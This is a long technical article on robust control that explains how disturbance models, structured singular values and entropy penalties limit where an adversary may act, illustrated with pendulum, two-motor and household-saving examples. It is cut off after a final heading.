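# Restricted disturbance models in robust control: where the adversary may act

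## What a disturbance model lets an adversary do

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs controllers for systems whose behavior isn't known exactly. An engineer works from a mathematical model, but the real machine differs from the model, and disturbances such as wind, a worn bearing or a faulty sensor push it off course. Engineers prepare for this by imagining an adversary who chooses the disturbances to do as much harm as possible. A controller that can handle the worst of these disturbances can also handle milder ones of the same kind. In robust reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, while a second program learns to disturb it.

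A disturbance model specifies which forces, signals or noise terms the adversary may use and how hard it may push. Somebody has to choose it before the design starts. Designing against an adversary that can push on one joint of a robot leads to a different controller than designing against one that can push on all of them, and the same controller can perform very differently against the two. *Robust and Resilient Control Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhu and Başar, 2011) repeats a warning from earlier work on power systems that a system robust to one type of perturbation may be fragile to another, so robustness is meaningful only relative to a class of perturbations.

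### A pendulum and its state equation

An inverted pendulum is a rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at the pivot below. Left alone, it falls over. To keep it up, a sensor measures its angle and speed of rotation, a controller computes a torque from them, and the motor applies the torque. This loop, called feedback control, repeats many times a second. In 2000, Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* used such a pendulum, with a 1 kg weight, a 1 m rod and a friction coefficient of 0.01, in an early attempt to bring the adversary into reinforcement learning.

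Write θ for the angle from upright and ω for the speed of rotation. Near the upright position the pendulum obeys

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = 9.8 θ − 0.01 ω + u + w

where u is the motor's torque and w is any other torque, say from a gust of wind. The 9.8 comes from gravity, and its plus sign is the reason the pendulum falls: the further it leans, the faster it leans further.

Engineers collect the numbers that describe the machine at one instant (here θ and ω) into a list x, the state, and write every linear system in the same way:

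dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Ew

The matrix A describes how the state moves by itself, B describes where the control enters, and E, the disturbance matrix, describes where the disturbance enters. Each column of E is one disturbance channel. The range of E is the set of directions in which the adversary can push the state. For the pendulum, E is the column (0, 1), so the adversary can directly change the speed but not the angle. The change in speed then changes the angle. The adversary can therefore affect many states even when the range of E is small.

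Papers use different letters for E. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, use separate matrices for random noise, the adversary and the control. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, add the disturbance directly to the state, so E is the identity matrix and the adversary can disturb each state variable separately. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026), several controllers share one system, and each controller's adversary acts through the same matrix as the other controllers' inputs.

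### Matched disturbances and gain margin

In the pendulum, the gust and the motor enter the same equation. A disturbance that enters where the control enters is called a matched disturbance. If w were known, the controller could subtract it from its usual input, and the gust would have no effect, provided the motor is strong enough. Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*, write the matched case as B(u + w), where u is the control. They estimate w from measurements and subtract the estimate from the control.

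Now suppose the motor needs a moment to build up torque. Torque becomes a third state variable, and the controller's command enters the torque equation while the gust still enters the speed equation. The disturbance is now unmatched, and the gust moves the rod before the motor has built up the torque to counter it. Motors, missile autopilots and flight controls all face unmatched disturbances, according to *An Approach to Mismatched Disturbance Rejection Control for Uncontrollable Systems* (2022), and it may be that no control scheme can entirely remove their effect on the state.

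Some guarantees cover only matched disturbances, which enter through the same channel as the control. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies control theory to a language model and proves that the system keeps a safety margin despite errors in the intervention that steers it. The proof assumes that all disturbances are matched, and the paper lists other disturbances as not covered.

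Gain margin, an older measure of robustness, is the factor by which one can raise or lower a loop's gain before the system becomes unstable. Multiplying the output of the pendulum controller u = −19.6 θ − 5 ω by a factor α changes the coefficient of θ in the speed equation to 9.8 − 19.6 α. The pendulum stays upright only if this coefficient is negative, so α must exceed one half, and the downward gain margin is a factor of 2. This simple model has no upward limit, though a delay between measurement and torque would create one.

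Changing the pendulum's weight illustrates the gain margin. Doubling the weight halves the acceleration that each unit of torque produces, which is the same as setting α to one half. This controller stabilizes a 1 kg pendulum, is at the limit of stability at 2 kg, and lets a 3 kg pendulum fall.

### Budget, timing and what the adversary sees

The matrix E determines where the adversary can act. A complete disturbance model also specifies how much and how fast it can act, and what information it can use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) specifies all of these for a small uncrewed aircraft. The adversary shifts six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine three forces and three turning moments on the airframe. Each coefficient must stay within a set interval and can change only by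 a limited amount in each 0.04-second time step. Both limits come from flight data. The adversary observes the aircraft's tracking error and its own current perturbation. The simulator also includes wind and sensor noise, but these are random and the adversary can't control them.

Different forms of budget permit different attacks. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) limits every component of the disturbance to a fixed size at every step, so the adversary can never apply a large disturbance but can keep applying small ones indefinitely. Lee and colleagues instead limit the average power over the whole run, which lets the adversary hold back and then use its whole budget at once. Trodden and colleagues fix the shape of the permitted set and scale it by a single number, then derive formulas for a scale at which no controller can keep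 the state within its limits.

Slow disturbances are easier to handle than fast ones. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues study disturbances that may be large but change little from step to step, such as icing on an aircraft's wing. An observer can track such a disturbance, so the controller has to guard only against the error in the estimate. If the designer includes the limit on size but leaves out the limit on the rate of change, the controller has to guard against a disturbance that jumps from one extreme to the other, and will rule out manoeuvres that are safe.

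A disturbance model also specifies what the controller and the adversary know. In the standard arrangement, which Trodden and colleagues adopt, the controller knows the current state but not the current disturbance. The adversary in Lee and colleagues' model may react to everything up to the present, including random noise, but can't foresee future noise. If nothing in the system is random, observing the state helps little to an adversary that knows the controller and the starting state, since it can compute the whole trajectory in advance. When there is noise, an adversary that sees the pendulum lean left can push it left, while one that can't see the pendulum has to guess which way to push.

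### The game between controller and adversary

To compare disturbances of different shapes, control theory measures their energy, the integral over time of the squared signal. The output z collects whatever the designer wants to keep small, typically the deviation of the state and the control effort. Robust control in its most common form, H-infinity control, is then a game:

minimise over u, maximise over w: ∫ (zᵀz − γ² wᵀw) dt

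The adversary maximizes the output energy minus γ² times the disturbance energy. Reducing γ lowers the penalty on disturbances, which makes the adversary stronger and the controller more cautious.

For a fixed controller and a system that starts at rest, the worst-case gain g is the square root of the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy that the adversary can achieve. The adversary tries to maximize output energy minus γ² times disturbance energy. If γ is larger than g, every nonzero disturbance makes this difference negative, so the adversary's best move is to do nothing. If γ is smaller than g, some disturbance makes the difference positive. Because the system is linear, doubling that disturbance quadruples the difference, so it has no upper limit. For the pendulum controller above, with the angle as the only output, g is 1/9.8, or about 0.102, and the worst disturbance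 is a steady push that lasts a long time.

H-infinity control minimizes the worst-case gain. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) explains that, for a system starting at rest, penalizing the disturbance's energy is equivalent to imposing a hard cap on it when the penalty weight is the lowest for which the game still has a solution.

For quadratic costs zᵀz = xᵀQx + uᵀRu and a fully visible state, the solution shows just where the choice of channels enters. The controller is u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx, and P is a matrix that solves the Riccati equation

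AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²EEᵀ)P = 0

Morimoto and Doya, and Zhu and Başar, both work with versions of the game's Riccati equation. The terms BR⁻¹Bᵀ and EEᵀ, which describe where the control and the adversary can act, appear in the same bracket with opposite signs. The worst disturbance is w = γ⁻²EᵀPx, where P solves the equation, so the adversary's action, like the control, is a fixed linear function of the state. A direction outside the range of E adds nothing to EEᵀ, so the calculation does not account for disturbances in that direction, and any protection against them is incidental.

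Reinforcement learning uses the same game without the matrices. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) describe a controller that chooses an action a from a set 𝒜 while an adversary chooses a disturbance w from a set 𝒲. The simulator then draws the next state from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a, w). The set 𝒲 and the code that applies w in the simulator together replace E. If w consists of two numbers that the simulator applies as horizontal and vertical forces on a robot's foot, the adversary has two disturbance channels. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let the adversary apply forces at points they had chosen beforehand on each robot's body. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, the adversary adds its disturbance to the controller's own action, which is again the matched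 case.

The linear game has an exact worst disturbance, whereas a learning adversary finds whatever disturbance its training leads it to. Lee and Lee state that their training objective is a ratio of cost to disturbance energy for one particular pair of policies, and they claim no formal H-infinity guarantee. A good score against a learned adversary can therefore mean either that the controller is robust or that the adversary learned badly.

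### A real attacker, or a stand-in for a wrong model

Sometimes the adversary is a real attacker. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic games for secure and resilient control system design*, cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted industrial control systems, and the Maroochy water breach, carried out by a disgruntled former employee. Trodden and colleagues interpret their disturbance both in the usual way and as the work of an attacker who watches the state and waits for the right moment to start injecting false data into the control signal.

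More often there is no attacker, and the adversary represents what the designer doesn't know about the system. Morimoto and Doya trained their controllers on the 1 kg pendulum, then tested them on one with a weight of 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3. Near the upright position, the heavy pendulum moves exactly as the light one would under an extra disturbance w = −(2/3)u − 0.09 ω. The errors in weight and friction therefore act as an extra torque, which enters through the one channel already in the state equation above. The controller trained against an adversary swung the heavy pendulum up and held it. The standard controller failed, though it had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum.

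The small-gain theorem justifies using a disturbance as a stand-in for model error. If the worst-case gain from w to z is at most γ, the loop stays stable under any stable model error that feeds z back into w with a gain below 1/γ. This guarantee covers only errors that enter through E, not errors in other equations.

The two readings call for different lists of channels. An attacker looks for the weakest point and is likely to use any channel the list omits, so the list must include every channel the attacker can reach. A model error enters only where the model is wrong, so the list needs only those channels. The error may even be harmless. In the heavy pendulum, for example, w depends on u and ω, so it can't be timed independently to do the most harm. The worst-case gain is a fair forecast for an attacker with the stated powers, but for a model error it is an upper bound, sometimes a very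 loose one.

### Two states and one omitted channel

A small example shows what an omitted channel can do. Two states each return to zero at their own rate, and each has its own disturbance:

dx₁/dt = −k₁x₁ + w₁

dx₂/dt = −k₂x₂ + w₂

The designer chooses the rates k₁ and k₂. They must add up to 10, as if two joints shared one power supply, and neither may fall below 0.1. Both states count as output.

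The worst-case gain through channel i is 1/kᵢ. Either equation can be written as w = dx/dt + kx. Squaring both sides and integrating from rest to some final time gives ∫w² = ∫(dx/dt)² + k²∫x² + k·x(end)². No term on the right is negative, so the output energy ∫x² is at most 1/k² times the disturbance energy ∫w². A constant disturbance approaches this limit as its duration grows. An adversary that can use both channels but has a fixed total energy does best to put all of it into the channel with the smaller k, so its gain is the larger of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂.

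| Rates (k₁, k₂) | Gain through w₁ | Gain through w₂ | Gain with both channels open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9.9, 0.1) | 0.101 | 10 | 10 |
| (8, 2) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (5, 5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A designer who models only w₁ makes k₁ as large as possible, picks (9.9, 0.1) and certifies a gain of 0.101. If w₂ also exists, the gain from w₂ can reach 10, which is 99 times the certified figure. A designer who models both channels picks (5, 5) and certifies a gain of 0.2. This is about twice the first certified gain, but when w₂ is present, the second controller's worst-case gain is fifty times smaller than the first's.

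Two separate things went wrong for the first designer. One is that the one-channel model understated the problem by making the controller look better than it was. This happens with any controller that is weak against disturbances in the omitted channel, however it was chosen. Suppose a mechanical linkage forced k₁ to be four times k₂. Then (8, 2) would be the only possible design. Omitting the channel would not change the machine, but the designer would still report 0.125 when the true value is 0.5.

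The other is bias. Here the designer does have a choice, and the optimiser uses it to move effort from the omitted channel to the modelled one. Under the model, any effort spent on k₂ is wasted, so the optimiser reduces k₂ as far as the constraints allow. The shift is larger when the optimiser is stronger and the design has more freedom.

The understatement and the bias also have different remedies. Testing the finished design with w₂ open exposes the understatement, but the design is still (9.9, 0.1), and only a new design with w₂ in the model removes the bias. The test does put an upper limit on the bias. An adversary with two channels can always leave one unused, so a controller's gain with both open is never below its gain with one. The first designer's 0.101 is the lowest one-channel gain available, so no controller can have a two-channel gain below 0.101. If the retest had also returned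 0.101, the design would have been optimal for both channels, and omitting w₂ would have done no harm. Here the retest returns 10, so the bias can have raised the two-channel gain by at most 9.899. The actual increase is 9.8, because the best achievable gain is 0.2.

Leaving a channel out also assumes that its disturbance is relatively weak. If w₂ has at most a fraction r of the strength of w₁, its gain becomes r/k₂, and the best split has k₂ equal to r times k₁, as long as that is at least 0.1. The design (9.9, 0.1) is therefore best only if r is about 0.01 or less. If the designer had modeled w₂ at a tenth of the strength of w₁, the best split would have been roughly (9.09, 0.91), with a certified gain of 0.11 instead of 0.101. A full-strength w₂ would then have a gain of 1.1 instead of 10.

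## The case for choosing the adversary's channels from knowledge of the system

In the two-state example, the designer who modeled both channels accepted about twice the gain through w₁. That is reasonable if w₂ exists, but the higher gain brings no benefit if nothing in the machine can push on the second state.

The case for restricting the adversary is that an adversary limited only in size takes whatever path does the most harm, including paths that match no part or wire in the real machine. A controller designed to withstand it gives up performance to guard against impossible events. Engineers call model error limited only in size unstructured uncertainty. Structured uncertainty can arise only in places the engineer has named, such as the gain of one motor or the mass of one link.

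In the late 1970s, control theorists had robustness tests for machines with several inputs and outputs, but the tests lumped all model error into one unknown block. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, called this assumption "too crude for many applications". Doyle (1982), in *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties*, offered a general method for errors with a known structure. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, named the measure used in this method the structured singular value.

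### The smallest error that breaks the loop

Split the system into two parts. M contains what the engineer trusts, which is the model of the machine together with its controller. Δ (delta) contains the errors. M turns the disturbances w into signals z, and the errors turn z back into disturbances:

z = Mw

w = Δz

Together these give (I − MΔ)z = 0. Normally the only solution is z = 0, and nothing circulates in the loop. If the determinant of I − MΔ is zero, other solutions exist, and a signal can keep itself going with no outside input. The loop is then at the edge of instability. The structured singular value, written μ, is

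μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

The size of Δ is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If μ is 5, an error of size 0.2 can destabilize the loop. If no allowed Δ makes the determinant zero, μ is zero by definition. In a machine with dynamics, M varies with frequency, so engineers compute μ at each frequency and take the largest value.

The designer uses knowledge of the system to decide which Δ are allowed. Packard and Doyle let Δ be zero everywhere except in blocks along its diagonal, with one block for each source of error. A full block is an unknown subsystem in which any input may affect any output. A repeated scalar is a single unknown number that appears in several places, such as a mass that appears in several equations. The blocks of Δ restrict the adversary more tightly than the disturbance matrix E does, because E specifies only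 where disturbances enter, while the blocks also specify which signal can drive which disturbance.

### A path that isn't in the machine

A two-by-two example shows how much this can matter. Let

M = [0 10; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Then z₁ = 10w₂ and z₂ = 0. Suppose the errors sit in two separate components, so that Δ has entries a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

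I − MΔ = [1 −10b; 0 1]

and its determinant is 1 whatever a and b are. No allowed error of any size destabilizes the loop, and μ is zero.

With a full Δ whose lower-left entry is d, the determinant becomes 1 − 10d, which is zero when d = 0.1. That single entry is enough, so μ is 10. M amplifies w₂ tenfold into z₁, and d closes the loop by carrying z₁ back to w₂. With separate components, z₁ can drive only w₁, which has no effect on anything.

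An engineer using the unstructured test would conclude that an error of 0.1 might destabilize the system, and would weaken the controller to reduce the factor of 10. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 makes the test a hundred times more pessimistic, though the actual danger is still zero. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) makes the general point that the unstructured test can be arbitrarily conservative, and describes a single perturbation limited only in size as "rarely adequate" for practical problems.

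The slides of a workshop lecture, NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025), contain a version with dynamics. Think of two motors with outputs v₁ and v₂ that act on two states:

dx₁/dt = v₁ + 10v₂

dx₂/dt = v₂

The controller commands u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. If the motors multiply their commands by 1 + a and 1 + b, the loop settles at the rates 1 + a and 1 + b. The system stays stable even if either motor loses nearly all its gain or its gain increases by any amount. But if a fraction d of the first command leaks into the second motor, the loop's characteristic polynomial becomes s² + (2 + 10d)s + 1, and the system goes unstable when d falls below −0.2. For a full Δ, NASA calculated a destabilizing error of nearly the same size, 0.196. The slides leave the engineer to decide whether such cross-coupling is physically realistic. It may not be if the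 two motors have separate wiring and amplifiers.

### Drawing up the list

Engineers usually build the list by asking how wrong the model of each part of the machine could be. Lecture slides from LSU (Louisiana State University) represent an actuator error as a multiplier on the input of the plant (the machine under control) and a sensor error as a multiplier on its output. They place errors in physical parameters, which matter most at low frequencies, in a feedback path around the plant. The engineer then attaches a weight to each error, a function that gives its maximum size at every frequency, and moves each error into its own block of Δ. Doyle notes that this rearrangement works for any linear interconnection of parts.

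The weights come from data or from known tolerances. One of the LSU examples is an industrial process whose gain lies between 4 and 9, time constant between 2 and 3, and delay between 1 and 2. The slides fit a curve to 50 points from a plot of how far the response can stray from a nominal model at each frequency. Pinto and colleagues used the same kind of knowledge to choose their adversary's points of attack.

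A short list of channels can still be a severe test. NASA's slides describe a plant with a weakly damped vibration at 13 radians per second. The vibration's frequency and damping may each be off by 20%, so the adversary controls two numbers. One controller responds less at high frequencies. The other contains a notch filter, tuned to cancel the vibration, and responds about twice as fast. Both look acceptable by the usual margins, and the notch design has the better phase margin, 65 degrees against 55. In the structured analysis, however, the first controller tolerates errors of about 63% in the two parameters, while the second goes unstable at less than 4%, when the vibration slows from 13 to about 12.5 radians per second.

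The method also covers performance. An engineer who wants to keep the worst-case gain from disturbances to tracking error below 1 adds a fictitious full block that feeds that error back into the disturbances. The gain stays below 1 for every allowed model error exactly when the enlarged loop is stable for every allowed Δ, including the fictitious block. Doyle calls this result the main benefit of using μ, since one calculation handles both outside disturbances and model errors.

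### Bounds in place of an exact value

Finding μ means searching for the smallest destabilizing error, and the search can get stuck at an error that is smallest only among those near it. Fu proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that, for errors in real physical parameters, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within any given factor of the true value unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

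Engineers therefore compute an upper and a lower bound. LTH's *Exercise 3*, a problem set from Lund University's engineering faculty, uses a family of matrices that includes

M = [0 10; 0.1 0]

The example now has a weak return path, so diagonal errors can destabilize the loop. The largest singular value of this M is 10, which is also the value of μ for a full Δ. Changing the units of z₁ and w₁ by a factor t can give a tighter upper bound for a diagonal Δ. The entries a and b don't change, but M becomes [0 10t; 0.1/t 0], whose largest singular value is the larger of 10t and 0.1/t. At t = 0.1 both equal 1, so μ is at most 1. When a = b = 1, the determinant is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, so an error of size 1 destabilizes the loop and μ is at least 1. Therefore μ = 1 for a diagonal Δ, and the unstructured test overestimates it by a factor of 10.

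An upper bound on μ guarantees that no error below a certain size can destabilize the loop. A lower bound comes with a specific error that does destabilize it, and the engineer can check whether that error could occur in the machine. If it couldn't, the list allows errors it shouldn't and needs to be narrowed.

In larger problems the bounds need not meet. Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997) proved in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of (D,G)-Scaling* that the standard upper bound is guaranteed to be exact only for very short lists of blocks, such as three full blocks, or one repeated scalar and one full block. Doyle reported that in extensive computations with complex-valued errors the bounds never differed by more than about 15%. With several real parameters the gap can be much larger. The French aerospace laboratory ONERA has pointed out that only their own authors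 have evaluated many of the practical algorithms, so engineers often have to rely on one commercial toolbox.

Restricting errors to real numbers uses more knowledge of the system, but it makes μ harder to compute and can make it unreliable. Packard and Doyle warn that when every error is real, μ can jump after a tiny change in the model. Since every model is slightly wrong, they doubt that μ is a useful measure of robustness in such cases. Adding some complex-valued uncertainty, which represents dynamics the engineer hasn't modeled, removes the jumps under mild conditions.

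Design is harder than analysis because the optimizer has to evaluate robustness for many candidate controllers. Hosseini-Ravanbod, Noll and Apkarian, in *Robustness via structured H∞/H∞ synthesis*, consider that μ takes too much computation to use inside an optimization. Replacing it with an unstructured measure can lead to what they call "a severe loss of performance". As a compromise, they optimize against unstructured errors but require less robustness than a full guarantee would. They then check the finished controller with μ, or an approximation to it, and adjust the requirement if the controller is not robust enough or too conservative.

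### Errors in the list itself

The obvious objection is that the list may omit errors the engineer doesn't know about. In NASA's two-motor example, an engineer who lists only separate motor errors will certify a loop that a leak of −0.2 makes unstable. A more accurate calculation of μ won't help, because the leak isn't among the allowed errors. Similar surprises are well known, such as the spinning satellite whose control loops each look safe when tested alone. Packard and Doyle themselves wrote that engineers needed more precise modeling methods to exploit the detailed structure of uncertainty.

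Besides knowing where an error enters, the designer has to choose a mathematical form for it. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, criticizes the "oversimplified" representation of errors in a test that Doyle proposed in 1979, before the structured singular value. The test puts a limit on the relative error in the loop's response at each frequency. If the only actual error is one parameter that varies widely, the limit has to be large, and it then admits many errors that never occur, including some that add state variables to the plant. A controller can therefore fail the test even though it keeps the loop stable for every value the parameter actually takes.

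The 1979 test is too wide, but it is also too narrow, because it applies only if the errors leave the number of unstable modes unchanged. Kwakernaak's second design example is a ship's autopilot with five operating conditions. One of the ship's modes is unstable in four of them and stable in the fifth, so the test can't cover all five.

His alternative is to write the plant as a fraction, P = N/D, and to allow separate errors in the numerator and the denominator. Let C be the controller, L = PC the loop gain, S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L), so that S + T = 1. Let r_D and r_N be the largest relative errors in D and N at each frequency, with the two errors sharing one budget. The loop is stable for all such errors exactly when

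|S r_D|² + |T r_N|² < 1

at every frequency. Feedback usually makes S small at low frequencies and T small at high ones. Errors in physical parameters, which act mostly at low frequencies, therefore belong in the denominator, and neglected fast dynamics belong in the numerator. Errors in the denominator can also turn a stable mode into an unstable one, which is what the ship needs.

Kwakernaak tries this on the plant 1/s², which describes a frictionless cart pushed by a force. The real cart has the transfer function g/(s²(1 + θs)), where g is an uncertain gain and θ is a lag in the motor. He treats the uncertain gain as a relative error of 1/g − 1 in the denominator, and the lag as an error in the numerator. For a loop with a bandwidth of 1, he expects the controller to tolerate values of 1/g − 1 up to almost 1, which means any g above about 0.5, and lags up to 1. The finished controller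 does somewhat better, since the loop is stable for every positive g when there is no lag, and for lags up to 1.179 when g = 1.

Under the 1979 test, the relative error would have been g − 1. Since T equals 1 at zero frequency for this plant, the test could at best have certified gains between 0 and 2. The denominator form covers gains above 0.5. Both forms describe the same error in the same motor, and the true range is all positive gains.

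Naming more sources of uncertainty doesn't always tighten the model. The LSU slides model a plant with two uncertain parameters in two ways. The first draws one disk around all the possible responses, which fits fairly closely. The second gives each parameter its own complex-valued error, which produces a larger disk because the errors can combine in ways that two real numbers can't.

Kwakernaak objects that a crude limit on size admits too much, and the same objection motivated the structured singular value. His criticism therefore does not support an unrestricted adversary. But his examples show that a designer can identify the right component and still describe its error badly.

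### Adding to the list

Defenders of restriction can reply that a list is easy to extend. When tests or an accident reveal a new source of error, the engineer adds a block with its own weight and repeats the analysis. In the two-motor example, the engineer adds the leak d to a list that already contains the motor errors a and b. If the errors are constant and both motors keep a positive gain, the loop is stable when 2 + a + b + 10d is positive. If each motor may be off by 20%, the worst case is a = b = −0.2, and the loop stays stable for any leak above −0.16. If measurements show that the leak never exceeds 0.05 in size, the controller needs no change.

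If the leak could be larger, the engineer can change the first command to u₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, which cancels the second motor's effect on the first state. With accurate motors, the characteristic polynomial is then (s + 1)² for every constant leak. The engineer would also have found the weakness by using a full Δ from the start, but would then have had to guard against every other cross-coupling too.

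The reply works only after somebody has found the missing error. Until then, the certificate looks the same as one based on a complete list. If a leak shows up on a test bench, engineers can repeat the calculation, but a leak that first appears in flight may destroy the aircraft.

But a designer can't always let the adversary act through every channel. Suppose the first motor also pushes directly on the second state, so that dx₂/dt = v₂ + εv₁. When ε reaches 0.1, both motors push the state in the same direction, and no controller can change the combination x₁ − 10x₂. An adversary that can alter any coefficient of this plant by 0.1 therefore defeats every controller. The designer can only measure ε, establish that it stays well below 0.1, and exclude larger values from the model.

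## The case for confining the adversary to the noise

To establish that ε stays well below 0.1, the designer needs measurements, and measurements contain noise. Noise can hide a relatively small error for years, but a large one shows up at once. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a version of robust control on this difference. Their decision maker, perhaps a household planning its savings, has a single model, suspects that it is slightly wrong, and guards only against errors that random noise could have hidden. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes this as surrounding the model with "a cloud of models". The noise terms in the model already serve as the list of channels, so nobody has to draw one up.

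### The noise matrix in place of E

The starting point is a model with random noise:

dx = f dt + σ dB

Here f is the drift, the rate at which the state would change without noise, given the current state and decision. B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding an independent, normally distributed shock at every instant. The noise matrix σ describes how strongly each shock pushes on each state. The adversary adds a shift h to the shocks:

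dx = (f + σh) dt + σ dB

So σ plays the same role as the disturbance matrix E. If a row of σ is zero, h cannot directly change that row's equation.

The shift may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can represent a wrong coefficient or a missing nonlinear term, as long as the error is in a noisy equation. The inverted pendulum fits this model well, because gusts and errors in weight and friction all enter the speed equation. The other equation only defines speed as the rate of change of the angle, so it can't be wrong, and the adversary doesn't need to act on it.

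### The price of a shift

The penalty on the adversary's choice of h is relative entropy, which measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart from data. Let p be the probability density of the data under the decision maker's model and q the density under the adversary's. Relative entropy is the average of log(q/p) over data generated by the adversary's model.

Take a single shock e. Under p it is standard normal, and under q it has mean h and the same variance. Then

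log(q/p) = −(e − h)²/2 + e²/2 = he − h²/2

Under q the average of e is h, so the average of the whole expression is h² − h²/2, or h²/2.

Suppose the adversary shifts an equation by d, and the noise in that equation has standard deviation s. Since d = sh, the relative entropy is d²/(2s²). The table gives the relative entropy for a shift of 0.1 at three noise levels. Its last column shows how often the best statistical test would pick the wrong model after one observation, if both models were equally likely beforehand.

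| Noise standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | Relative entropy | Chance of picking the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

As the noise shrinks to zero, the penalty for a given error goes to infinity. An error of 0.1 is therefore reasonable to guard against in one equation and ruled out in another solely because the assumed noise differs. The penalty also has to be judged against the amount of data. With a noise level of 0.1 and a steady shift of the same size, the chance of picking the wrong model falls from 31% with one observation to 0.6% with 25.

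### Continuous time and Girsanov's theorem

If we divide T seconds of continuous time into steps of length Δ, the noise in each step has standard deviation √Δ. The adversary moves the mean of this noise by hΔ, or h√Δ standard deviations, which gives a relative entropy of h²Δ/2 per step. There are T/Δ steps, so the total is h²T/2, which does not depend on the step length.

Girsanov's theorem makes the link exact. Shifting the drift of Brownian motion by h is the same as reweighting the probability of each path by

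M = exp(∫h dB − ½∫h² dt)

Sargent (2019) derives the relative entropy from the adversary's model, in which dB equals h dt plus the increment of a new Brownian motion. Substituting this into log M gives an integral with respect to the new Brownian motion, which averages to zero, plus ½∫h² dt. The relative entropy is therefore the average of ½∫h² dt under the adversary's model.

If the adversary instead changes the volatility, multiplying the noise's standard deviation by k, each step adds (k² − 1 − ln k²)/2 to the relative entropy, however short the step. For k = 1.1 this is about 0.0097. Over 100 seconds, the total is 0.97 with one observation a second and 969 with a thousand. With continuous observation the relative entropy is infinite, because even a short stretch of the path contains enough fluctuations to determine their size exactly. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues let the adversary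 alter the drift but not the volatility.

The model also has to allow for errors that never go away. Without discounting, a permanent shift would add up to infinite entropy over an infinite future. Keeping the total finite would require errors to die out, and the decision maker's beliefs would eventually merge with the truth. The model therefore discounts future entropy, just as it discounts future utility. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent shift of 0.1 standard deviations has a discounted entropy of 0.1, so the decision maker can continue to fear error.

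In discrete time there are only finitely many observations, so a change in variance has finite relative entropy. Hansen and Sargent's discrete-time models still let the adversary change only the mean. But Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty*, let it choose any noise distribution within an entropy limit, and find that the worst one changes both the mean and the variance. Suppose a system has one state, its noise has variance 1, and the weight on future losses is a fifth of the penalty on entropy. By their formula, the worst-case variance is 1.25, and the mean moves by a quarter of the predicted next state. If the noise variance is 0.01 instead, the variance rises by only 0.2%, and the mean moves by 0.2% of the predicted state.

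### The worst shift

Let V(x) be the lowest expected future cost from state x, and ∇V its gradient, which lists how fast that cost rises as each state rises. If θ is the price of a unit of entropy, the adversary chooses h to maximize

∇Vᵀσh − (θ/2)|h|²

The solution is h = σᵀ∇V/θ, which adds |σᵀ∇V|²/(2θ) to the cost. For linear systems with quadratic costs, this gives the Riccati equation of the ordinary game between controller and adversary, with σσᵀ in place of EEᵀ.

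Hansen and colleagues show that the same equation describes someone who trusts the model completely but is more averse to risk than usual. Such a person sees no risk in a model equation without noise, however risk-averse they are, which helps explain why the adversary is confined to the noise.

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, apply the idea to a state with two parts. The decision maker influences one part, whose equation has no noise. The other part, such as prices, evolves on its own and is noisy, and the decision maker doubts only this second equation. In such a linear-quadratic problem, the size of the noise affects the best decision only if the decision maker fears that the model is wrong. A modeler may therefore have chosen the noise level when it had no effect on the decision, but the robust version uses it to determine what to guard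 against.

### A household that fears for its income

QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* works through a model of saving that Hansen, Sargent and a co-author fitted to US quarterly data from 1970 to 1996. Income has a persistent and a temporary component, whose shocks have estimated standard deviations of 0.108 and 0.155. The adversary's penalty for lowering income by 0.1 in one quarter is 0.43 if it uses the persistent component and 0.21 if it uses the temporary one. The persistent component is still the better target because the household responds more to a persistent loss. In a simplified version of the model without consumption habits, the household cuts consumption by 41% of a persistent loss and 2% of a temporary one.

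The penalties on the adversary in this example come from data, which is how the method is meant to work. But the equation for the household's capital has no noise, so the adversary can't lower the return on savings, however small the penalty. Fear of losing income makes the household save more, and the extra savings go into the one asset that the adversary can't affect. This resembles the bias in the two-state example.

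### Why a quiet equation may deserve trust

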